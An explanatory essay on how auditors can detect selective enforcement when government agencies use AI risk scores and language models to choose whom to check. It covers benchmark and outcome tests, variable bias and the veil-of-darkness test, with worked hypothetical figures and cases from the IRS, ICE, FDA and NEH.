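# Detecting selective enforcement when government agencies delegate discretion to AI systems

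## How AI systems come to decide whom an agency checks

Selective enforcement means applying a rule more strictly to one group than to others whose conduct gives the same grounds for action. For example, a tax office might audit one ethnic group's returns on weaker suspicion than everyone else's, or a benefits department might stop foreign-born claimants' payments over discrepancies it overlooks for other claimants. Even when a rule treats every group the same, officials can enforce it selectively through their choices about whom to check and what to do next, and software now makes or shapes many of those choices.

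Agencies have to choose whom to check because they have far too few staff to pursue every possible violation. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates that taxpayers did not voluntarily pay $688 billion of their 2021 taxes on time. Underreporting accounts for $542 billion of that, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (TIGTA, 2025), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax. The IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that headcount has hardly changed since, despite more than 4,000 new hires. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

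IRS policy requires staff who pick returns for audit to use professional judgment to select enough returns of every class to give all taxpayers equitable consideration. They must also use statistics on the probability of substantial error and make efficient use of examiners' time. These aims conflict because concentrating audits on the returns most likely to be wrong is more efficient, but spreading them more widely is more equitable. Staff have discretion over how to balance the two, and whoever builds or configures the selection software takes over some of that discretion.

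### Disparity, double standard and intention

People who accuse an agency of unfair enforcement tend to conflate three things that need different evidence. A disparity is a difference in rates, as when officials check 8 percent of one group and 4 percent of another. A double standard is a difference in thresholds, where a group's threshold is the level of true risk above which the agency selects its members. True risk is the probability of a violation given everything the agency knew when it decided. An intention to disfavour exists when somebody means to treat a group worse.

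Suppose a benefits department pays 10,000 people in group A and 10,000 in group B, and checks anyone whose true risk is above 0.30, meaning a 30 percent chance of a violation. If 400 people in A and 800 in B are above that line, the department checks B at twice the rate of A. This is a disparity but not a double standard, because the same line applies to both groups. Now suppose the department keeps the 0.30 line for A but uses 0.20 for B, and B is the lower-risk group, with only 400 members above 0.20. The department then checks 4 percent of each group, so there is no disparity. But there is a double standard, because the department checks a member of B whose risk is 0.25 and does not check a member of A with the same risk.

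Selective enforcement can be unintentional. A careless choice of training data can lower one group's threshold for being checked without any official wanting it, though a court may still ask for proof of intent. When an agency chooses whom to check, selective enforcement is a double standard. Later in the process it can take other forms, such as a harsher penalty for the same finding.

### One claim, five stages

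Marta, an invented claimant, cleans offices for two employers and receives a housing allowance. In March, her benefits department has 40,000 allowances up for renewal but only enough investigators to check 1,000 properly.

Those 40,000 claims make up the pool, which covers everyone the department could have selected, whether or not it did. Someone decided whom the pool would include, and any comparison within it leaves out everyone else.

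In the next stage, flagging, software gives each claim a score that estimates its risk. Marta's claim scores 0.33. The department has set the cut-off at 0.30, so the software flags her claim along with 1,999 others.

In human review, a caseworker with a few minutes per claim opens the claimant's file. The screen shows her score and two reasons for it: her income varies from month to month, and she recently changed address. He could dismiss the flag, as he and his colleagues do with half of them, but he sends it on.

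Then comes the action. The department could telephone her. Instead it suspends the allowance and writes to ask for bank statements.

The letter goes to Marta's old address and she misses the deadline. The investigator records the outcome as "overpayment, claimant did not respond" and closes the file. The database now lists a violation, although nobody has established that Marta broke a rule. It has no outcome for the 39,000 claims that no one investigated.

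The AI system chooses which claims to flag from all 40,000, while human review draws only from the 2,000 flagged claims. A group can be treated evenly at one stage and badly at the next, so saying that an agency "selects" one group more often means little without specifying the stage.

### Three forms of delegation

In Marta's case, the AI system produced a risk score. The IRS has several models that do this. One, the Line Anomaly Recommender, scores each line of a return, and the return as a whole, for noncompliance. For individual returns, according to TIGTA, a model took over sorting that staff used to do by hand, which freed 14 of them to conduct audits. In most of the IRS's compliance tools, the software produces a score or a recommendation and an official then decides whether to proceed, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO counted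 43 AI projects for tax compliance and fraud in June 2025, 18 of them in operation. Immigration enforcement also uses risk scores. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* describes a "Hurricane Score", which estimates how likely non-citizens in monitoring programmes are to break the programmes' terms.

Automated rules are conditions that people write and software applies, such as "check every claim with a new address and two employers". Clear recent examples are hard to find. The nearest is from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US funding agency. The Jackpot's *When DOGE Unleashed ChatGPT on the Humanities* reports that in 2025 staff from outside the agency used some three dozen keywords to list disfavoured grants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is piloting one-day inspections, which are a borderline case. The FDA (2026)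 says it picks sites by product type, past inspection results and operational characteristics, which sounds like a set of rules. But Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026) adds that AI identifies the low-risk sites, so the criteria may well rely on a model. Sites selected for the pilot get a lighter check than usual. When an agency selects for leniency, it can treat a group more strictly by passing it over.

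A language model can read the file itself and recommend what to do. One example is unusually well documented because grant recipients sued and obtained emails, spreadsheets and testimony. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) describes how an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, submitted short grant descriptions to ChatGPT. His standard question was "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", to be answered yes or no with a brief explanation. He never defined DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes. DOGE used lists that included these answers to terminate more than 1,400 grants, and McMahon held that the terminations violated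 free speech and equal protection. The case concerned grants, but an agency could use the same kind of question to choose which tax returns or benefit claims to inspect.

Enforcement agencies already use language models closer to the point of selection. According to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems, a language model has summarised public tips to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and recommended a case category for each since May 2025. The FDA announced in June 2025 that it was using its language-model assistant, Elsa, to identify high-priority inspection targets. An inspection driven by AI from start to finish was still theoretical in May 2026, according to Skadden's account of an FDA official's remarks.

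Official labels are a poor guide to which of these systems matter. US agencies must class an AI system as "high impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Homeland Security put 35 law-enforcement uses in that class for 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), but it listed the ICE tip tool as "not high-impact". An analyst looks at each tip, but the recommended category affects which tips the analyst reaches first. Reviewers also usually have more than one system to examine. According to a document that the Star-Telegram cites, the IRS has more than 100 business systems and 700 methods for finding cases worth pursuing. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reports that the agency has not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI uses.

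### Score and true risk

Some notation makes the difference between a score and true risk exact.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Marta's case |
|---|---|---|
| G | the group a person belongs to | B |
| D | 1 if the agency selects the case at the stage in question, 0 if not | 1 at the flag |
| Y | 1 if there is a violation, 0 if not | unknown, though the file has 1 |
| R | true risk: the probability that Y = 1, given everything the agency knew when it decided | 0.22 |
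| t_A, t_B | the threshold on true risk for each group | 0.30 and 0.20 |

The agency sets D = 1 when R is above the threshold t for the person's group, and a double standard means that groups A and B have different thresholds, t_A and t_B.

Marta's department applies a single cut-off of 0.30 to everyone's score, and the software never receives anyone's group. But suppose the score is accurate for group A and 1.5 times the true risk for group B. The single cut-off then sets two thresholds on true risk, 0.30 for group A and 0.30 ÷ 1.5 = 0.20 for group B. Marta, who is in group B, had a true risk of 0.22, so she scored 0.33 and her allowance was suspended. A claimant in group A with the same true risk scored 0.22 and heard nothing.

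Different cut-offs on the score can also produce the same threshold on true risk. If the department raised the cut-off for group B to 0.45, both groups would face a true-risk threshold of 0.30, since 0.45 ÷ 1.5 = 0.30. So whether the cut-offs in the program code are the same or different, an auditor can't tell from them alone whether there is a double standard.

Real scores are not simply a constant multiple of true risk. A model uses only part of what an agency knows, so two members of group B with equal true risk can get different scores and fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. The cut-off therefore doesn't correspond to a single level of true risk, and t_B is best read as the average true risk of members of B whose scores just reach it. Nobody observes R. The agency has a score for every claim, but it learns about Y only where someone investigated, and only as well as the investigator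 recorded it.

### Where stricter treatment can enter

A group's threshold can drop at seven points: the target developers train the model to predict, the past enforcement data, the input features, the cut-off, the division of staff between types of case, the written instructions, and staff overrides.

The target is the measurable thing developers use in place of "violation". The IRS models that TIGTA examined learn how the lines of current returns normally relate to one another and pick out returns that depart from the pattern. They do not learn from the results of earlier audits, which keeps old enforcement habits out, but they could give inflated scores to people whose finances are lawful but uncommon. This risk is an inference from the design, not a TIGTA finding. TIGTA wants the IRS to feed audit results back into the models, which would tie scores more closely to actual errors.

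It would also let in the past enforcement data. As Marta's file shows, if members of group B move house more often and miss more letters, a model that learns from closed files will treat missed letters as violations and overstate the whole group's risk. This error is harder to correct when data is scarce. IRS officials told GAO that staff cuts will mean fewer audits, which may leave too few recorded outcomes to retrain models reliably.

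Input features can be proxies for group membership when the software has no field for it. Postcode is the familiar example, and in Marta's case the number of employers might be another. Language models add more possible proxies because they take in free text. The entry for the ICE tip tool lists no demographic variables, but a tip can contain a surname, a neighbourhood or a country of birth.

The cut-off is mostly a staffing decision, since an agency lowers it until its investigators have enough to do. If an agency uses different cut-offs for different regions or types of claim, they will affect groups differently wherever the groups are unevenly spread across those regions or types.

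Dividing staff between types of case has the same effect without a visible cut-off. Suppose two queues each hold 10,000 claims with the same spread of risk, but one has staff for 800 checks and the other for 200. If each team starts with the riskiest claims, the first checks the top 8 percent of its queue and the second only the top 2 percent, so people in the first queue face a lower threshold. The IRS has used staffing to reduce checks instead. After acknowledging racial disparities in its selection of audits for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, it tested two new selection models and moved examiners to other work, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*. It had set no goals for judging whether either step was working.

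Written instructions matter most with language models, where wording can set the threshold for flagging a case, as a number would. "Relate at all" is a very low threshold, and leaving DEI undefined let the threshold vary from one grant to the next. An instruction to treat "inconsistent income" as suspicious would lower the threshold for anyone paid by the hour, whatever its writer intended.

In the last step, caseworkers can override the software. Suppose it flags 100 claims from each group, all equally risky, and caseworkers dismiss 60 of the flags in group A and 40 in group B. The agency is then left with 40 flagged claims from group A and 60 from group B, even though the software treated the groups alike. Reviewers may also hardly override at all. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) distinguishes flaws in a model from the habits of the people who use it, such as relying too heavily on a risk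 score and looking for familiar patterns of fraud. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) warns that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. At the NEH, the acting chairman did object, writing to DOGE that cancelling a project was unjustified where the stated rationale showed no DEI component. McMahon found that the two DOGE employees rejected the acting chairman's recommendation, and the termination letters went out over his name.

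## Benchmark tests: comparing how often each group is selected

A benchmark test compares the selection rates of two groups, usually after adjusting for relevant differences between them. It doesn't require knowing who broke a rule, so an auditor can run it before anyone investigates a case. According to *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025), researchers have used it in nearly every field where they study discrimination. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding whom to count and what to adjust for is hard, and researchers have argued about both for decades.

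### From a pool to an adjusted ratio

The auditor first picks a stage and lists everyone the agency could have selected at it. At the flagging stage in Marta's department, the pool is the 40,000 claims up for renewal. Suppose 30,000 come from group A and 10,000 from group B, and the software flagged 1,200 claims from A and 800 from B. The selection rates are then 4 percent for A and 8 percent for B, and the ratio of B's rate to A's is 2.0.

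The next step is to adjust for differences in risk. The simplest way is to split the pool by a factor related to risk and compare the groups' selection rates within each part. Claimants whose income varies from month to month may well make more reporting errors, and here they are much more common in group B.

| Income | Group A flagged | Group B flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 480 of 24,000 (2%) | 80 of 4,000 (2%) |
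| Varying | 720 of 6,000 (12%) | 720 of 6,000 (12%) |
| All claims | 1,200 of 30,000 (4%) | 800 of 10,000 (8%) |

The software flags both groups at the same rate within each type of income, so the adjusted ratio is 1.0. The entire raw gap comes from the groups' different mixes of income types.

With a dozen characteristics instead of one, most cells of such a table would be nearly empty. Auditors then turn to matching or regression. Matching pairs each claim from group B with a claim from group A that is alike in the relevant respects. Claims without a counterpart drop out, so the result holds only for the kinds of claimant found in both groups. Regression keeps every claim and fits one equation to them all:

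log [ p / (1 − p) ] = a + b·G + c₁X₁ + c₂X₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the agency selects the claim, p / (1 − p) is the odds of selection, G is 1 for group B and 0 for group A, and the X's are the characteristics the auditor adjusts for. The group coefficient b is the difference in log odds between a member of B and a member of A with the same X's, and e^b is the odds ratio. For Marta's department, b is 0.74 (an odds ratio of 2.1) with no X's in the equation and zero when type of income is included. In *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel call the version with a very long list of X's a "kitchen-sink" model, and note that researchers commonly read a remaining group effect as evidence of discriminatory intent.

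That reading assumes, often without auditors saying so, that the groups have the same distribution of true risk after adjustment. Only then does a higher adjusted rate imply a lower threshold. The assumption doesn't hold in Marta's department, where inflated scores for group B give it a threshold of 0.20, compared with 0.30 for A. If the software still flags 12 percent of each group's varying-income claims, then the same share of claimants exceeds 0.20 in B as exceeds 0.30 in A. Group B is therefore lower risk but is checked just as often, and the adjusted ratio of 1.0 hides its lower threshold.

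### The wrong denominator

Police forces rarely have a list of everyone their officers could have stopped, so analysts have often used the resident population instead. An early analysis in Oakland, California, found that 56 percent of the drivers police stopped were Black, compared with 35 percent of residents. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) explain in *Testing for Racial Profiling in Traffic Stops* that such a comparison proves little, because car ownership and travel habits vary by race, some drivers live elsewhere, and groups may commit traffic offences at different rates. Police also patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, which may reflect calls for help or discrimination at an earlier stage.

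Some researchers have posted observers at the roadside to count drivers, which by one estimate takes 800 hours of work per survey. The result depends on which offence the observers count. On the New Jersey Turnpike, one survey found that nearly all drivers, whatever their race, exceeded the speed limit by at least 5 miles per hour. Another survey on the same stretch found that Black drivers were more likely than others to exceed 80 miles per hour. The first survey is the better benchmark if troopers stop anyone over the limit, and the second is better if they stop only the fastest drivers.

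*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to measuring the population at risk. It used location data for 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida, which showed how fast each was travelling whether or not an officer noticed. Minority drivers were 24 to 33 percent more likely to receive a speeding citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed. An officer must stop the driver and then write the ticket, so the figure combines two stages.

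An agency with a caseload usually has a better denominator, but an auditor can still pick the wrong one. Suppose group B makes up a tenth of the million people in Marta's city. The software flagged 800 of B's 100,000 residents and 1,200 of the other 900,000, so the ratio of B's flag rate to everyone else's is 6.0. If the auditor divides by the number of claims up for renewal instead, the ratio is 2.0. Most of the larger ratio arises because B's residents are more likely to apply for a housing allowance.

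Lists of cases also have gaps. The pool for Immigration and Customs Enforcement's tip-sorting tool consists of tips, so it depends on whom members of the public decide to report. An auditor can learn something about the tool by comparing how it categorises tips about different groups, but the comparison gives no information about people who were never reported.

### Omitted variables and the Boston mortgage study

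Omitted-variable bias is the error that comes from not adjusting for a factor that legitimately affects selection. The best-documented dispute about it concerns mortgage lending, where being selected means being refused a loan. In October 1991, newly released US data showed that lenders had refused Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. The lenders replied that the data left out credit history, loan size relative to property value, and other factors they consider.

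For *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992), the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston sought to fill the gap by asking 131 lenders for 38 further pieces of information on each application. The request covered all their Black and Hispanic applicants from 1990 and a random sample of white applicants. In the final sample of 3,062 applications, lenders had refused 28.1 percent of the minority applicants and 10.3 percent of the white applicants, a ratio of 2.7. The lenders were partly right, since minority applicants had, on average, less wealth, weaker credit histories and larger loans relative to the value of the home. Adjusting for these and other characteristics cut the ratio to roughly 1.6. Minority applicants with the same characteristics as white applicants would have been refused 17 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for white applicants.

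The race coefficient in the study's main regression was 0.68, which nearly doubles the odds of refusal. But the probability of refusal rises by only 56 percent, because odds grow faster than probabilities when the outcome is fairly common. Reading an odds ratio as a ratio of selection rates therefore exaggerates the gap.

Lenders approved 97 percent of minority applicants with unblemished credentials. But more than 80 percent of all borrowers had at least one blemish, and lenders could decide whether a strength such as a large down payment made up for a flaw such as high debts. Munnell and colleagues concluded that lenders seemed more willing to overlook flaws in white applicants' credentials. Caseworkers have similar discretion when their agency lets them dismiss a flag.

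The study drew so much criticism that Browne and Tootell, who co-wrote it, published a long reply in 1995. They sorted the objections into five groups: default rates, omitted variables, the form of the equation, how well it fitted, and errors in the data. The argument about default rates is an argument about outcome tests. Many of the supposedly missing variables were in the study's appendix or had close substitutes there. Adding liquid assets, or whether a gift helped pay the deposit, did not change the effect of race.

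One added variable did lower the race coefficient, by about one standard deviation, though the coefficient remained statistically significant. The variable was lenders' answers to a survey question about whether each applicant's credit history met the lender's own guidelines. Browne and Tootell argued that it did not belong in the equation because it partly restated the decision. Lenders had answered the question knowing whether they had approved the loan, and they recorded some refused applicants with virtually no credit problems as failing the guidelines. Benefits files contain similar entries, such as a caseworker's note that a claimant was "uncooperative", written after the decision to suspend.

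Another critic, Mark Zandi, blamed the local economy. In an exchange published as American Banker's *Critique of Boston Lending Study Missed the Mark*, he pointed out that lower-priced homes had lost nearly 20 percent of their value in 1990 in the county where 60 percent of the minority applicants lived. But the race coefficient went up when the original study added a separate term for each of more than 500 census tracts, which would account for a fall in prices across a whole tract.

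Glennon and Stengel (1994), economists at a bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, then re-examined the data in *An Evaluation of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's Study*. They agreed with many of the criticisms of the model and found numerous errors in what lenders had reported. Correcting the obvious errors barely changed the results, and race still had a large effect in better-performing versions of the equation. They attributed about half the gap in refusals to the characteristics of applicants and neighbourhoods, and half to differences in treatment by race. They called this a "qualified confirmation" because the data could not settle several remaining objections.

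No list of controls can be proved complete, so it is more useful to ask how strong a missing factor would have to be to explain the disparity. To account for a ratio of 1.6, a single yes-or-no factor must be at least 1.6 times as common among minority applicants as among white applicants and multiply the risk of refusal by at least 1.6. Meeting both minimums is usually not enough. For example, a factor that triples the risk of refusal and is shared by 30 percent of minority applicants and 10 percent of white applicants would produce a ratio of only 1.33. Critics can check a proposed explanation against figures like these.

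### Controls that carry the discrimination

An analyst who adjusts for everything in the file to avoid omitted-variable bias risks the opposite mistake, included-variable bias, which is error from adjusting for something that is itself a means of discrimination.

A hypothetical department checks everyone in the north of a city whose true risk exceeds 0.30, and everyone in the south whose true risk exceeds 0.20. Risk has the same distribution in both areas and both groups, with 5 percent of people above 0.30 and 10 percent above 0.20. Most of group A lives in the north and most of group B in the south.

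| | Checked in the north | Checked in the south | Checked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 of 8,000 (5%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 600 of 10,000 (6%) |
| Group B | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 800 of 8,000 (10%) | 900 of 10,000 (9%) |

The two groups are equally risky, but the average threshold is 0.28 for members of A and 0.22 for members of B. The raw ratio is 1.5, and adjusting for neighbourhood lowers it to 1.0. The adjustment removes the difference in treatment that the auditor was looking for, so the auditor reports none.

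Suppose instead that the department uses a threshold of 0.30 everywhere, and that people in the south really are riskier, with 10 percent of them above 0.30. Every number in the table stays the same, but there is no double standard, and adjusting for neighbourhood gives the right answer. The auditor can't distinguish the two cities from selection rates alone, and needs evidence of whether neighbourhood predicts violations, and how strongly.

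Courts and regulators have faced this problem outside enforcement. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) discusses *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the US Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. A regression that adjusted for diplomas would have made the racial gap look smaller by treating the disputed rule as a legitimate reason for it. Similarly, adjusting for a borrower's neighbourhood would hide redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in minority areas.

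Jung and colleagues also tested how much the choice of controls matters, using 2.2 million stops of pedestrians in New York. They compared a standard regression on all the recorded characteristics with one that adjusts only for each person's estimated risk of carrying a weapon. The gaps between the rates at which police searched white people and Black or Hispanic people were substantially larger in the second. So adding controls does not necessarily make a regression more cautious. The most tempting control for an AI-assisted agency is the system's own score, which is supposed to summarise risk. Adjusting for it would make Marta's department look perfectly even-handed, because the bias is in the score and everyone who scores above 0.30 gets a flag.

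### Records that begin after a biased step

Police records include the people officers stopped but not those they saw and let pass. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows how this omission can distort studies of what officers do after a stop. If officers need stronger suspicion to stop white people than to stop minorities, the white people in the records will tend to pose a greater threat than the minority civilians. Comparing how often officers used force on each group will then understate bias against minorities, and may suggest bias against white people.

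The same thing can happen in a benefits department. In the figures below, each group has 100 claims with a serious discrepancy and 400 with a minor one. The department opens a file on every discrepancy in group B but on only a quarter of the minor ones in group A. Caseworkers then suspend some of the claims, and are twice as likely to suspend a claim over a minor discrepancy if the claimant is in group B.

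| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious: suspended, of files opened | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Minor: suspended, of files opened | 10 of 100 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| All files | 90 of 200 (45%) | 160 of 500 (32%) |

Group B fares worse at both stages, but the extra minor cases that the first stage let in have lowered its suspension rate. An auditor who sees only the bottom row would therefore wrongly conclude that caseworkers are lenient towards group B.

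Knox and colleagues applied a correction to New York data. A conventional analysis implied that police had handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of racial bias between 2003 and 2013, while their own estimate was about 56,000. With the correction, the share of force against these groups that they classed as discriminatory rose from 10 percent to 39 percent. These figures depend on how many of the original stops were discriminatory. The records can't show this, so they relied on earlier research. They later published a corrigendum and an erratum correcting details about one table of estimates.

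Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that the problem is less general than it sounds. They consider a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people whom the police have arrested, perhaps unfairly. A researcher can study the prosecutor's decision alone by asking how the charging rate among those arrested would differ if the case file described each person as Black instead of white. If D₁ is the arrest and D₂ is the charge, this difference is the average of D₂(Black) − D₂(white) over cases where D₁ = 1. Because the arrest came before the prosecutor saw the file, bias in the arrest does not by itself invalidate the comparison.

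The comparison can fail when the prosecutor had information that the researcher lacks. For example, it fails if prosecutors read witness statements that are missing from the research data and are more often available in white suspects' cases. In the benefits example, an auditor needs to know how serious each discrepancy was to compare similar cases and find the 10 and 20 percent figures. Without that information, the auditor has only the overall figures of 45 and 32 percent.

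In *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) agreed with Knox and colleagues, finding in their reanalysis that ignoring how police select whom to detain may severely understate the disparity in police violence. They warned that effects defined only among people already detained need careful interpretation, and proposed a ratio of risks that is easier to interpret and needs weaker assumptions. The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Comparing charging decisions among arrested people can show that a prosecutor treated them fairly, but it doesn't test whether the police did, and an unfair arrest harms the person whatever the prosecutor decides.

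An auditor has an advantage when software makes the selection, because a scoring system must process even the claims it doesn't flag, whereas an officer makes no record of the drivers he ignores. If the department keeps the scores of all 40,000 claims, an auditor can compare the groups at the first stage as well as the second.

### Stops before and after dark

Some designs need no outside benchmark. Grogger and Ridgeway's "veil of darkness" test uses the fact that police find it harder to see a driver's race at night. If officers use race in deciding whom to stop, Black drivers should make up a larger share of stops in daylight than in darkness.

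Different people are on the road at noon and at midnight, so Grogger and Ridgeway used only the hours that are light in summer and dark in winter, in Oakland from 5:19 to 9:06 in the evening. Someone driving home at 6:30 probably does so all year round. Comparing light and dark stops at the same clock time therefore holds the pool roughly constant without anyone having to count it. The test statistic is

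K = (odds that a driver stopped in daylight is Black) ÷ (odds that a driver stopped in darkness is Black)

and a value above 1 suggests profiling.

Restricting the comparison to evening hours narrowed the gap between daylight and darkness. Across all hours, Black drivers made up 49 percent of daylight stops and 65 percent of stops in the dark. Within the evening window, the figures were 52 and 57 percent, which makes K about 0.8. Adjusting for clock time raised K to about 0.9, and Grogger and Ridgeway concluded that there was little evidence of profiling. But with only 1,130 stops in the window, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.2, so the data are also compatible with moderate profiling.

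Monitors estimated that officers had failed to report as many as 70 percent of stops early in the study. These missing records do not bias the comparison between daylight and darkness if, for each race, officers reported the same share of stops in both conditions, even if that share differed between races.

Street lighting is a more serious problem, because it lets officers see drivers at night and pushes K towards 1. When Horrace and Rohlin (2016), in *How Dark is Dark*, added the locations of streetlights to an analysis of Syracuse, New York, the results moved towards a finding of profiling. Drivers may also change how they drive in response to profiling. Ross, Ross and Kalinowski (2017), in *Endogenous Driving Behavior in Veil of Darkness Tests for Racial Profiling*, argue that the test then cannot distinguish discrimination from its reverse. If Black drivers take extra care in daylight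 because they expect officers to single them out, fewer of them give grounds for a stop, and K falls where profiling is worst. Nonetheless, Ankney, in *5-Year Study Shows Police Stop Black Drivers Less Often at Night*, reports that Stanford researchers found the pattern in the title, which profiling would predict, in a larger dataset of 95 million traffic stops.

### Officers compared with their colleagues

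Internal benchmarking compares each officer with colleagues who work in similar conditions. The analyst compares one officer's stops with other officers' stops, selecting or giving more weight to those made at similar times and places. If 80 percent of the people the officer stops are Black, compared with 55 percent for the matched colleagues, the patrol area probably does not explain the difference. In his slides *Racial profiling analysis* (2007), Greg Ridgeway presented the method as a way to identify potential problem officers.

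Ridgeway and John MacDonald (2009) applied it to about 500,000 pedestrian stops in New York. Of nearly 3,000 officers, they flagged 15 whose stops involved a substantially greater share of Black and Hispanic people than the benchmark predicted. They set a demanding standard because testing 3,000 blameless officers at the usual 5 percent level would flag about 150 of them by chance.

The method finds officers who depart from the local norm, so a short list of names doesn't show that the rest of the force is unbiased. If every officer stops Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion than other pedestrians, none of them will stand out.

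### Comparing offices and model versions

In an AI-assisted agency, an auditor can compare offices instead of individual officers. Suppose ten benefits offices receive flags from the same software. The auditor matches flagged claims on score, claim type and the reasons shown on the screen, then compares how often caseworkers in each office dismiss flags for groups A and B. If nine offices dismiss half the flags in both groups, but the tenth dismisses 60 percent for group A and 40 percent for group B, the tenth office needs a closer look. The reason is probably local, such as a manager's instructions or the habits of a few caseworkers.

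Comparing offices will not reveal a fault in the software they share. If the model overestimates group B's risk, it does so in all ten offices, so none of them stands out. Delegating a decision to one central system makes this comparison miss more, because it replaces many people's differing habits with a single pattern.

An update to the model can reveal what the offices have in common, because it changes how the software selects claims from one day to the next while the people in the pool stay much the same. Suppose the software flagged 120 claims from group A and 60 from group B in the four weeks before an update, then 120 and 80 in the four weeks after. The ratio of B's flags to A's rose from 0.50 to 0.67, a factor of 1.33. The auditor doesn't need to know the mix of claims coming up for renewal, as long as it did not change. A difference of 20 flags could still be due to chance, so a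 real audit would need more cases.

Darkness hides the driver's race, which makes night-time stops a natural reference, but neither version of a model can serve as one. If the new version flags group B more often, it may have introduced a bias against B, or it may have corrected an old tendency to overlook violations in that group. Updates that remove a single input are easier to interpret. If the department drops postcode from the model and B's share of flags falls, postcode had been raising that share. Whether it did so legitimately is the same question as with the two halves of the city.

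A before-and-after comparison can also mislead when other changes coincide with a new model. Renewals may follow a seasonal pattern, and an agency may change the cut-off or reassign staff in the same month it installs the model. The comparison then mixes the effects of these changes, as could have happened with the new models and staff moves at the IRS. Introducing the update in some offices a few weeks before the others would help, because the offices still waiting would show the effects of the season and any agency-wide changes.

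## Outcome tests: comparing how often scrutiny finds a violation

An outcome test compares hit rates, meaning the share of each group's selected cases in which the agency confirms a violation. It uses only the cases the agency selected, so unlike a benchmark test, it doesn't require a sound list of everyone the agency could have selected or the right adjustments. If officials check one group on weaker suspicion, a larger share of the people they check in that group will have done nothing wrong, so a lower hit rate is a sign of a lower threshold.

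The test goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who applied it to lending. In his *Nobel Lecture*, Becker (1993) argued that comparing refusal rates, as the Boston mortgage study did, is the wrong procedure, and that researchers should ask whether loans to minority borrowers are more profitable. A bank that discriminates will accept barely profitable white applicants and turn down similar Black ones, so the Black applicants it accepts should be more profitable on average. A higher success rate in lending therefore suggests a stricter standard. The inference is reversed in enforcement, where selection is a burden and the group that officials treat more strictly has the lower success rate.

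In the notation used earlier, a group's hit rate is the average true risk of the members the agency selects:

hit rate = average of R among members of the group with R > t

Suppose two groups have identical risk distributions. In each, 1,000 people have a true risk of 50 percent, 2,000 have a risk of 25 percent, and everyone else is far below 20 percent. A department sets a threshold of 30 percent for group A, so it checks 1,000 people and finds 500 violations, a hit rate of 50 percent. It sets a threshold of 20 percent for group B, so it checks 3,000 people and finds 1,000 violations, a hit rate of 33 percent. The lower hit rate correctly identifies B as the group facing the double standard, and the auditor needs no information about the people the department didn't check.

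A hit rate reflects every decision that led up to the check, so it can't by itself show which stage is at fault. Suppose software flags 100 claims from each group, half with a 60 percent risk of a violation and half with a 30 percent risk. The software has treated the groups alike. But if caseworkers then dismissed the 50 weaker flags in group A and a random 50 in group B, the hit rates would be 60 and 45 percent, and the caseworkers would have caused the difference.

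### Infra-marginality

To compare thresholds directly, an auditor would need to know the risk of the person in each group who only just qualified for selection. The hit rate averages over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it. If one group has a larger share of such people, its hit rate will be higher even when the thresholds are equal. This problem is called infra-marginality.

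In the example below, each group has 1,000 members, and the agency checks everyone whose true risk is above 25 percent.

| True risk | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 people, 80 violations | 20 people, 16 violations |
| 30% | 100 people, 30 violations | 180 people, 54 violations |
| 5% | 800 people, none checked | 800 people, none checked |
| Hit rate | 110 of 200 (55%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

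The agency applies the same threshold to both groups and checks 200 people from each. An outcome test still indicates a double standard against group B, because group A has five times as many people with a risk of 80 percent.

The test can also suggest that the agency favours the group it is treating badly. If 100 of the 800 low-risk people in each group instead had a risk of 20 percent, and the agency lowered its threshold to 15 percent for group A alone, it would check 300 members of A and find 130 violations. A's hit rate would fall to 43 percent, but B's would stay at 35 percent, so the test would still indicate bias against B.

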